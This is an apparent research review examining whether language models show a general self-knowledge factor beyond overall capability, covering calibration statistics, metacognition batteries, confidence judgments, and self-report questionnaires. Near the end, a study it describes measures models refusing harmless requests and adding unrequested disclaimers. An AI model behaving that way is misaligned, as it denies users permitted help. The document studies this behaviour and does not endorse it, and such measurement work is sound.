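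Two tests can correlate weakly even when one factor dominates. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that accounts for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet HumanEval, a coding test, correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, though this figure may come from very few models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in older models, all correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. If capability has several parts, subtracting one overall score won't remove all of it.

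### Taking model size out

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the general factor was largely a proxy for model size. Kearns noted that neither earlier study had included size in its factor model, and that the three-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.70, while researchers usually want at least 0.90.

Kearns's data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 language and reasoning tasks. The method starts by estimating the score that size alone would predict. For task i and a model with n parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the prediction is

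predicted score = c_i + (1 − c_i) / (1 + exp(−α_i (log n − β_i)))

where c_i is the score from guessing, β_i is the log size at which the curve is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α_i is its steepness. Suppose a task has four options, so that c_i is 0.25, and the halfway point is at 10 billion parameters. The curve predicts 62.5% for a model of that size. A model that gets 70% has a residual of +7.5 points, which means that it does better than its size predicts.

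Kearns then correlated the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 but stayed positive, so models that did better than their size predicted on one task still tended to do so on others. Controlling for size doesn't remove differences in training data and methods, which can be large even among models of equal size.

The full method, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, puts size inside the factor analysis. It first reverses the curve above, which stretches differences between scores near guessing or near perfection. It then estimates five factors, each of which depends partly on size:

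f_k = w_k log n + u_k

Here w_k is the effect of model size on factor k, and u_k is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor only appeared because of differences in size.

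That conclusion goes too far. When Kearns analysed the transformed scores without the size term, the three largest factors still accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation split the dominant factor and adding size made almost no difference. The model's factors can also correlate, so a general ability could still exist in those correlations. Size explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor (R² = 0.474).

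Most developers of the leading models don't publish their models' size, so Zhu used release date instead. Removing the date trend lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Zhu notes that the adjustment also removes real progress, because later models have better data and training. Neither size nor date can adequately replace a direct measure of capability.

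### Correcting the correlations

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly safety tests correlate with overall capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' results on each safety test. Researchers can use the same method for self-knowledge tests, but they should leave those tests out of the benchmarks used to compute the capability score. Otherwise, the capability score will partly reflect self-knowledge.

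The earlier formula for removing capability assumed that both self-knowledge scores correlate with it equally. If they correlate with it at a and b, and with each other at r, the partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two self-knowledge scores correlate at 0.6, and their correlations with capability are 0.8 and 0.7. Capability alone would make them correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.04 / 0.43, or about 0.09. With 20 models, its 95% interval would run from −0.38 to 0.53, so the data would fit both a moderate shared ability beyond capability and none.

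Errors in the capability score make this correction too weak. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.56 only because both depend on capability, so their true partial correlation is zero. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.7, its correlations with the two scores fall from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.67 and 0.59, and the measured partial correlation is 0.28. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence of a self-knowledge factor.

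The capability score used to correct self-knowledge tests can measure the wrong capability, which is probably a bigger problem than random noise. Long benchmarks are very reliable, with a median reliability of 0.97 in Ilić and Gignac's study. But if two self-knowledge tests both depend on following unusual instructions, and the capability score comes from exam questions, skill at following instructions will still affect both tests after the correction. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at plain language modelling (−0.50). A capability score based mostly on reasoning would therefore be the wrong correction for a test that depends on language modelling, and vice versa.

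Controlling for capability can also remove real self-knowledge. Suppose one self-monitoring mechanism drives both scores, with loadings of 0.8, and correlates at 0.9 with capability because mainly strong models develop it. The scores then correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.72 with capability, which leaves a partial correlation of 0.25. If capability fully determined how good the mechanism was, the partial correlation would be zero. By this report's definition, there would be no general self-knowledge factor, even though every strong model would have a self-monitoring mechanism that drives both scores.

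Self-knowledge may also raise capability, for example by helping a model catch its own mistakes. Suppose two uncorrelated kinds of self-knowledge both do this, and each correlates at 0.5 with capability. Among equally capable models, those weak in one kind tend to be strong in the other, so their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is −0.33. The partial correlation formula uses only the pairwise correlations, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which capability improves self-knowledge.

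A researcher can apply the same correction to each model's score by predicting the score from capability and keeping the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If the fits are straight lines, the correlation between two sets of residuals equals the partial correlation. Residuals also let the researcher fit a curve where a line is wrong, as Kearns did, and then use the results in a factor analysis. Fitting the wrong shape creates false correlations. For example, if two scores both level off among strong models, the residuals from straight-line fits will both tend to be high in the middle of the capability range and low at the ends.

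Residuals are also noisier than the scores they come from. If a score has a reliability of 0.7 and correlates at 0.7 with capability, subtracting the part that capability predicts removes 49% of the score's variance, all of it real. That leaves 21% real variance and 30% noise, so the residual's reliability is 0.21 / 0.51, or 0.41. A researcher who corrects for capability therefore needs longer tests or more models than one who doesn't.

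A bifactor model estimates capability and self-knowledge together:

x_i = λ_i g + μ_i s + e_i

All tests, including ordinary benchmarks, can load on the capability factor g, but only self-knowledge tests load on the self-knowledge factor s, which is uncorrelated with g. If two self-knowledge tests load on g at 0.8 and 0.7 and on s at 0.2 each, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as before. The factor model treats each benchmark as an imperfect measure of capability, so noise in any one benchmark affects the results less.

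However, bifactor models need a lot of data. With six benchmarks and four self-knowledge tests, there are 24 unknowns: ten loadings on g, four on s and ten error variances. The s factor also reflects anything else the self-knowledge tests have in common, such as a language model's confidence level or its skill with an answer format.

Ilić and Gignac had trouble fitting a factor model even with data from 591 language models. They had planned a model with four abilities under one general factor, but it gave negative variances, which are impossible. They then tried a bifactor model, with an extra factor for knowledge and reading. To get an acceptable fit, they had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained, including one pair they added only after the software suggested it. With only 20 language models, such choices could decide whether a self-knowledge factor appears.

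### Correcting the scores

Researchers can also choose a score that depends less on capability. Ren and colleagues compared two calibration scores across chat models on MMLU. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. Root-mean-square calibration error, a variant of the ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. Two researchers with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether calibration is just capability, depending on which score they used.

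The difference arises because the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers among those with the same confidence. Model A in the earlier example had no calibration error, so its Brier score of 0.21 came from the second term, 0.7 × 0.3. That term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a score measures self-knowledge, since random numbers would have one too.

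Meta-d′/d′ adjusts for skill at the questions, but not for other capabilities, such as understanding how to use the confidence scale. It is also unstable when skill is low. An error of 0.3 in meta-d′ changes the ratio by 0.15 if d′ is 2, but by 0.6 if d′ is 0.5. Errors in d′ also push measured skill and the ratio in opposite directions. If a lucky choice of questions raises a model's d′ but not its meta-d′, the model will look more skilled than it is, and its ratio will be too low.

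### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

In April 2026 Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 questions in six tasks. Five tasks, with 452 questions, cover learning made-up words, judging claims, social reasoning, attention, and comparing quantities. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it is right. The main score is

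withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model scores 40 points if it withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and zero if it keeps or withdraws everything.

Five models, four of them Google's Gemini models, kept almost every answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers, although it got every question right in four of the five tasks. Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest at 39.4.

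The accuracy and sensitivity rankings in Cacioli look mostly unrelated, although the paper calls them largely inverted. Leaving out R1, GLM-5 came first in accuracy but ninth in withdraw delta, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth in accuracy and second in delta. However, the paper also gives a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and delta, and a true inversion would be close to −1. Among the 12 models in the published ranking table, the rank correlation is only about −0.19. The weak relationship would still be useful if it meant that the delta measured sensitivity without measuring capability.

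A simpler explanation is that the delta is very noisy for accurate models because they make so few mistakes. Sonnet's delta of 93 points on comparing quantities contributed a lot to its first place. It got 86 of the 88 questions right (97.7%), and it withdrew both wrong answers and six right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its average delta would have fallen from 39.4 to 29.4 and it would have ranked fourth. GLM-5's delta of 59 points on social reasoning similarly comes from withdrawing three of its five wrong answers.

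Strong models' mistakes also tend to be harder to notice. The word-learning task includes six trick questions, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on it. GLM-5 got nothing else wrong in that task, so it had no ordinary mistakes to withdraw. GPT-5.4 nano made 28 mistakes there, at most six of them on trick questions. A weaker model can therefore get a higher delta just because more of its mistakes are easy to notice. Choosing questions for each model so that all models are about equally accurate would reduce this problem.

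Cacioli supports the inversion with a companion study that used token probabilities to test four open models on 224,000 factual questions and answers. The rankings by AUROC and by meta-d′/d′ were both the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. With so many trials, there is little noise within each model's results. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an exact reversal would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

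In each of the sixth task's 72 questions, a model can answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and get half credit, or decline for a quarter. Across the 20 models, the share of questions answered directly correlated at 0.17 with the average withdraw delta (interval −0.29 to 0.57), and the rank correlation was −0.14. Cacioli takes this as tentative evidence that judging an answer afterwards (retrospective monitoring) and deciding beforehand whether to seek help (prospective regulation) are separate abilities, but acknowledges that 20 models are too few to establish it.

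Besides covering too few models, this correlation relies on the share of direct answers, which measures how confident a model is but gives little information about whether it asks for help on the right questions. Cacioli describes Sonnet as monitoring without regulating because it answered 98.6% of questions directly. But Sonnet scored 0.91 on the task, and a model with the same accuracy that knew in advance which questions it would get wrong would still have answered about 91% directly. A better score would compare how often a model asks for help on questions it would get wrong with how often it does so on questions it would get right. If a general self-knowledge factor exists, this score should correlate with the withdraw delta, but it is unclear whether the share of direct answers should.

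The six tasks had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.54, which implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.16. Cacioli interprets this as a sign that monitoring is partly domain-specific. That may be right, but noise would also lower alpha, and each model answered each question only once.

### Equally capable models that differ

Tests of situational knowledge face the same confound. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed six studies of situational awareness, three with evidence for it and three with evidence against. Its searches ended in August 2025, so its conclusions about what models can do are out of date, but its criticism of the tests is less dated. SAD scores correlate moderately with MMLU scores, so SAD may not measure anything specific. A model that recognises a public benchmark may also have memorised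 it, without knowing anything about its own situation.

It isn't clear how much a moderate correlation with overall capability undermines a self-knowledge test. Ren and colleagues found that ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and they counted any correlation below 0.40 as low. A test that falls between these values could measure something besides capability, or it could just be a noisier capability test.

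The best evidence that self-knowledge tests measure something beyond overall capability comes from pairs of equally capable models with very different scores. The pair from *AwarenessBench* described earlier is one example. In the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked sixth and seventh in accuracy, but their average withdraw deltas were −1.0 and 27.9 points. Accuracy can't explain this gap, but an answering habit might. Gemini kept 97.1% of its answers, so it could hardly have had a high delta unless nearly all the answers it withdrew were wrong.

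So these pairs are evidence against a pure capability account, but they don't establish discriminant validity for self-knowledge. To support a general factor, we would also want the same model in each pair to do better on other kinds of self-knowledge tests, including some that don't involve keeping or withdrawing answers.

Zhu proposes two checks for whether a new benchmark measures something distinct. The first is to remove the trend with release date from every score and look for a separate factor. The second is to predict the new benchmark from the existing ones and test whether several factors do this better than a single average. The checks can give conflicting results. Four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work formed no factor of their own, yet with linear methods, several factors predicted them better than one average did. Tree-based methods gave the opposite result.

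A researcher could easily adapt the second check by predicting calibration from capability alone, then adding scores for self-recognition, self-prediction and situational knowledge. If these scores improved predictions for models left out of the fitting, the four kinds of self-knowledge would have something in common beyond the measured capability, though what they share could still be an answering habit.

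### What trends with size can show

Cacioli compared models of different sizes in three families on the 90-question claim-judging task. As models got larger, the withdraw delta fell in one family, rose in another and stayed about level in the third. The last column of the table gives the five-task average where the paper reports it.

| Family | Model | Delta on judging claims | Average delta |
|---|---|---|---|
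| Qwen 3 | 80B Instruct | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| | 235B | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| | Coder 480B | 11.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | nano | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| | mini | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| | full model | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 18.3 | not given |
| | 12B | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| | 27B | 16.7 | 10.9 |

Cacioli concludes that no universal law relates size to metacognitive sensitivity, but the data are too limited to rule one out. Three unrelated numbers will be in rising or falling order a third of the time by chance. If a model gets 20 of the 90 questions wrong and withdraws 30% of those answers, the standard error of that share is about 10 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 14. The total decline in the Qwen family is 19 points, and it disappears in the average over five tasks. The largest Qwen model is also specialized for programming, so the models differ in more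 than size.

Even a clear trend with model size would be hard to interpret. If calibration and self-recognition both improve with size, that shows only that both benefit from something larger models have. Shoe size and vocabulary both increase as children grow, without reflecting a common ability. The shape of the trend also depends on which models a researcher includes. In Ilić and Gignac's data, general ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and much more slowly after that, so including a few very small models could make almost any two scores correlate.

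Opposite trends would be more informative. If larger models trained on the same data with the same methods were better at self-prediction but worse calibrated, a single factor that raises both scores couldn't explain the change by itself. Cacioli reports a fall in sensitivity at constant accuracy when the Qwen models judge claims. That would also be hard to attribute to capability if it held up with more questions and a larger model that wasn't a programming specialist.

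## Factor analyses of models' confidence and self-descriptions

The test batteries provide only a few accuracy scores per model. Researchers have far more data on what models report about themselves, including thousands of judgements about which questions they can answer and tens of thousands of answers to personality questionnaires. Factor analyses of these reports find a dominant factor, but most of it seems to come from the difficulty of the questions and models' answering habits, so it probably doesn't supply the missing evidence for a general self-knowledge factor.

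### Yes-or-no confidence

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models can judge which questions they in particular can answer, without trying them. To count as individuated metacognition, this ability had to go beyond what any model could tell from reading the question. They asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 questions from each. For each question, a model gave a brief reason and then a yes or no. The researchers turned SQuAD, a reading test, into a test of general knowledge by leaving out the passage that contains the answer.

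Two models can rank questions identically by difficulty and still give different answers if one has a lower threshold for answering yes. The table shows invented results for two pairs of models on 600 questions.

| Pair | Both say yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both say no | Ordinary correlation | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
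| Uneven | 300 | 240 | 0 | 60 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

In the uneven pair, A answers yes to 540 questions and B to 300, and B never answers yes where A answers no. Two models that rank the questions the same way but use different cut-offs would produce this pattern. In the even pair, each model answers yes to 300 questions, and the disagreements go both ways. The ordinary correlation is the same for both pairs, so it doesn't show whether two models differ in their cut-offs or their rankings.

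Tetrachoric correlation can. It assumes that each yes or no comes from a hidden, normally distributed signal, and that a model says yes whenever its signal is above a threshold. How often the model says yes determines the threshold. The tetrachoric correlation ρ is the correlation between the two hidden signals that would produce the observed share of questions on which both models say yes. When both models say yes half the time, as in the even pair, the relation is

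share both yes = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

A share of one third gives a ρ of 0.5.

Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and took the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. They built the baseline for parallel analysis by shuffling each model's answers among the questions a hundred times, instead of using random numbers. Shuffling preserves each model's proportion of yes answers but removes any agreement between models about which questions are hard. The table gives each eigenvalue as a share of the total variance, for the judgements models made before attempting the questions.

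| Benchmark | Subject | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | General knowledge | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench | Clauses in contracts | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| MathBench | Competition mathematics | 0.25 | 0.12 |

On SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, the first eigenvalue was far above the baseline. Moran and Whiting conclude that models share one sense of difficulty on factual questions and differ mainly in their thresholds. They treat the results for mathematics and programming as exploratory, partly because some of those matrices had negative eigenvalues. A true correlation matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, because a weighted sum of scores can't have a negative variance.

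The evidence for a single factor is weaker than this summary suggests, even on factual questions. LegalBench has two nearly equal eigenvalues, both above the baseline. On SQuAD, the first eigenvalue is 1.88 times the second, a smaller ratio than the 2.15 on MathBench, where the researchers found no single scale of difficulty. They attribute part of the second eigenvalue to models that answer yes to nearly every question or almost none, because correlations with such models are noisy. They may be right, but a real second factor could also contribute.

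In any case, this factor describes how questions differ, whereas a general self-knowledge factor would describe how models differ. The rows of the table are questions instead of models, and the columns are models instead of tests, so the factor is how answerable the questions look. If twenty people judged which of a thousand hills were steep, their judgements would also have a dominant factor, steepness, but it would not show that some of the people were better judges of slopes than others. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between confidence, which belongs to one model and its response, and difficulty, which depends on a population of solvers.

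### Whose performance confidence predicts

A model's confidence could still reflect its own abilities, beyond this shared sense of difficulty. Moran and Whiting tested this with pairwise calibration. Suppose Claude says that it can answer a question and Gemini says that it can't. If each model's confidence reflects its own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions like this. For each question, the researchers subtracted one model's confidence from the other's and did the same with their results, so each difference was 1, 0 or −1. They measured how well the two differences agreed using Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation that corrects for ties.

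The average τ-b over all pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench. These values are statistically distinguishable from zero but very small. For example, suppose Claude and Gemini are given 1,000 questions, and each is the only one to say yes on 100 of them and the only one to be right on 100. By chance, the 100 questions on which only Claude says yes would include about ten that only Claude gets right and ten that only Gemini gets right. If the split were 12 to 8 in Claude's favour, and 12 to 8 in Gemini's favour on the 100 questions where only Gemini says yes, τ-b would be about 0.038.

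A covariance shows why the value can be so low even when each model's confidence predicts its own results. Let p be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

cov(p_A − p_B, c_A − c_B) = cov(p_A, c_A) + cov(p_B, c_B) − cov(p_A, c_B) − cov(p_B, c_A)

The terms with a plus sign measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and those with a minus sign measure how well it predicts the other model's. If confidence reflects only how hard the questions are for both models, the terms cancel. To estimate the value without the minus terms, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its confidence and result on each question together. On every benchmark except MathBench, the real values were far below this second baseline. Claude's confidence predicted Gemini's results about as well as it predicted Claude's.

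The small remaining effect seems to come from differences in overall accuracy. Pairing a strong model that usually says yes with a weak one that usually says no gives a positive τ-b even if neither can distinguish between questions. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared everywhere except on MathBench.

The researchers also checked whether the shared sense of difficulty was correct. They scored each SQuAD question on the confidence factor and on a factor extracted in the same way from the models' right and wrong answers. The two scores correlated at 0.591. The correlation fell to 0.230 when they kept only contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right. It also fell on the other benchmarks, for example from 0.431 to 0.075 on OmniMath and from 0.376 to 0.189 on MMLU-Pro. So the models mostly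 recognised questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong.

Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because removing the extremes lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation is equally strong throughout. It's hard to say how large that part is. The paper reports 1,015 contested SQuAD questions but a full sample of only 1,000.

### The exception in mathematics

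On MathBench, pairwise calibration persisted when the models compared were equally accurate. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning, where the median τ-b was 0.129. The effect was not statistically significant in pairs where both models or neither had such training.

The written reasons explained the difference. When asked whether they could solve a problem, many of the reasoning models tried to solve it and based their answer on how the attempt went. The researchers counted a response as an attempt if it had at least three of five features: phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation, words such as "substitute", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. They had no independent labels to test this rule against, but they read a sample of the responses and report that the difference between the two groups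 of models was large.

Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends on the definition. The resulting confidence can be accurate, so it would improve a calibration score, but it doesn't meet the definition of individuated metacognition, which excludes trying the question first. This resembles the silent self-simulation that may explain Binder and colleagues' results. A model with this skill could do well on both self-prediction and calibration tests, and the two scores would correlate because both depend on its ability to solve problems. Asking for only a yes or no would stop the model from working through the question in writing, but not from doing so silently.

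### What a yes or no leaves out

Moran and Whiting acknowledge several limits. They took one yes-or-no answer per model and question, with output randomness turned off, so a model that was 55% sure and one that was 99% sure could both say yes. They assumed the hidden signals were normally distributed and did not test this. Many benchmark questions are also ambiguous, and removing their context probably made that worse.

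The models' written reasons contained information that their yes-or-no answers did not reflect. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer would be right from surface features of the question and the written reason, such as length and hedging words. They compared it with the share of yes answers when one model judged each question 20 times. For Gemini Flash on LegalBench, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.79, while the model's share of yes answers had 0.47. For GPT-4o on SQuAD, the model did better, with 0.73 against the classifier's 0.68. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from marked answers while the models got no feedback. Still, it suggests that a model's output can contain more information about its chances of being right than its yes or no does.

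Finer measures of confidence may also capture more model-specific information. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) grouped questions by how many of three other models had solved them. Within these groups, stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74. With only four groups, questions in the same group probably still differed in how hard they were for models in general. Even so, the result makes it risky to generalise from yes-or-no answers to every kind of confidence.

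One of Moran and Whiting's results compares models with one another, as a search for a general factor requires. Models that said yes more often on one set of questions tended to do so on others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. The median comes from five sets of judgements on only two benchmarks, SQuAD and MathBench, and in four of the ten pairs of sets, both sets come from the same benchmark. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.77. The correlation is tentative evidence that models' confidence levels carry over from one subject to another, much as people's do, but confidence level isn't a measure of self-knowledge.

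### Answering style

Survey researchers have long studied acquiescence, an answering style in which people agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Tjuatja and colleagues with the first explicit test of it in language models, in 2024. They found no consistent pattern, but they used only 176 questions.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, ran a much larger test with 56 models. Their method relies on pairs of statements with opposite meanings. For example, someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". The researchers describe the answer of respondent i to statement j as

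x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the trait, b_i is the answering style and ε_ij is noise. The key k_j is +1 if agreement indicates more of the trait and −1 if it indicates less.

Suppose someone answering on a scale from 1 to 5 averages 4 on the worry statements and 2 on the calm ones. Their trait score is the midpoint, 3, plus half the difference between the averages, which gives 4. Their style score is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint, which gives 0. A model that averages 4 on both sets has a trait score of 3 and a style score of +1. We can tell from its answers that it picks high numbers, but not how anxious it is.

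In this statistical model, the covariance between the two averages across respondents equals the variance of style minus the variance of the trait. It is negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in style, and positive if they differ more in style. Among 20,993 people who took a 300-item personality test, the correlations between the averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the 56 language models, they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. The researchers estimated that answering style made up 81 to 90% of the variation between models but only 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave every statement the same number, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

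Answering style was weaker in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones, though still stronger than in humans. Among open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, it declined only slightly with size. Meyer and colleagues also found that a questionnaire's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on its share of reversed statements. If agreement always counts towards the trait, a model that tends to choose high numbers will look very consistent.

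Self-knowledge tests can have the same flaw. Suppose a model must judge whether it can answer each question in one test and whether it wrote each text in another, and yes is correct for 80% of the items in both. A model that ignores the content and says yes to a share q of the items scores 0.2 + 0.6q on each test. If models differ only in q, their scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, even though the models use no self-knowledge. If yes is correct for only 20% of the texts, the score on that test is 0.8 − 0.6q and the correlation is −1. If yes is correct for half the items, every such model scores 50%, so differences in how often models say yes produce no correlation.

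Answering style is also easy to find in data on confidence. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed data from the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, in which 20 models chose to keep, withdraw or bet on their answers. It summarised each model's style with six indices based on those that clinicians use to detect distorted questionnaire answers. Two components accounted for 94.6% of the variance in these indices. One mainly reflects how readily a model withdraws answers, including right ones, and the other how readily it keeps wrong answers and bets on them.

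That percentage is weak evidence about how models are built, because the indices overlap. The share of right answers withdrawn correlates at 0.99 with the share withdrawn on questions where most models kept their answers. Another index, the withdraw delta with its sign reversed, can be calculated exactly from two of the others. Six indices that overlap this much would probably reduce to a few components in almost any set of models.

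Cacioli's check against correctness is more useful because it shows that most of the models had a little metacognitive sensitivity, which the two style components alone would not have revealed. Four models failed the style screen, for example by keeping at least 95% of their wrong answers. In the other 16, the average correlation between keeping an answer and its being right was 0.18, and the correlation was significantly positive in 14. The four that failed averaged −0.20, almost entirely because of DeepSeek-R1, at −0.80; the other three were between −0.03 and 0.05. The gap between the groups is partly a result of the screen itself, since withdrawing more right than wrong answers was one reason to fail.

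### Questionnaires about the self

Testing for a general factor requires a table with models as rows, which questionnaire studies provide. In 2024, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* reported that the factors in models' answers to human questionnaires were largely arbitrary and very different from those in people's answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for any structure in models' answers. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety, values and well-being, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first principal component of these scores accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for 12.0%.

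This component is about as large as the one in the earlier example with two separate factors (45%), so its size alone doesn't establish a single cause. The researchers also scored each questionnaire by the main factor in the models' answers rather than by its own scoring key. If one answering habit affected many questionnaires, this method would tend to pick it up in each.

Plisiecki and colleagues suspected that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. They tested this by asking the models to answer as a typical human would. A model that denies having feelings can still describe how people feel, so models should disagree less under this instruction, especially about statements on inner life. The variance between models fell by about 61% on a typical statement. The statements with the largest relative drops included ones about mental imagery, inner speech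 and empathy, but also one about persistence at work. A score that gave more weight to statements with larger drops correlated at 0.864 with the component, though both were calculated from the same original answers.

Three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, rated a sample of the statements on six properties. Statements about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and statements that would make a person look good tended to correlate negatively. Both relations held after controlling for the other properties. Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly statements correlated with the component. Readiness to claim experiences therefore partly explains the component, but social desirability had a larger coefficient.

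The component may also partly reflect a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Seven of the ten statements with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. They include "How I dress is important to me" and "I often act on the spur of the moment". In the standard form, 1 means very true and 4 means very false. If the researchers used this form without reversing the numbers, models that scored high on the component agreed with these statements, as they did with the statements that their emotions felt overwhelming and that their colleagues were their friends.

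GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score on the component, at −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5. The models describe themselves very differently, but these scores don't measure which descriptions are accurate. A factor in self-reports is evidence of self-knowledge only if someone has checked the reports against the facts, and for many of these statements, such as those about loneliness or grief, there are no agreed facts to check against.

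### Checking self-descriptions against behaviour

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote checkable statements about things language models visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five were very internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and they reappeared when Contreras analysed separate halves of the data.

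Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these for the same five qualities. If models described themselves accurately, those that claimed to be more cautious should have behaved more cautiously.

| Quality | Correlation of self-description with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 |
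| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain such a low value, because the attenuation formula implies that a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as roughly 0.27 to 0.38 with these reliabilities. Guardedness is the clearest case of disagreement because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

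Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is fairly close to the maximum possible with such noisy ratings, but with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity was also nearly uncorrelated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

The behavioural evidence rests on 20 user requests, which may not have given models enough occasion to be deferential or guarded. Contreras also found that the models' ranking on short scenarios with four options was unrelated to their ranking on agree-or-disagree statements about the same qualities. Poor self-knowledge would explain the low correlations, but so would a way of answering surveys that doesn't carry over to ordinary conversation.

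The choice of judge can also make self-descriptions look more accurate than they are. Contreras had three language models rate all 2,500 responses. These judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the models' self-descriptions, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. This was one of five comparisons, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). Still, a researcher who used only AI judges might have concluded that models know how helpful they are.

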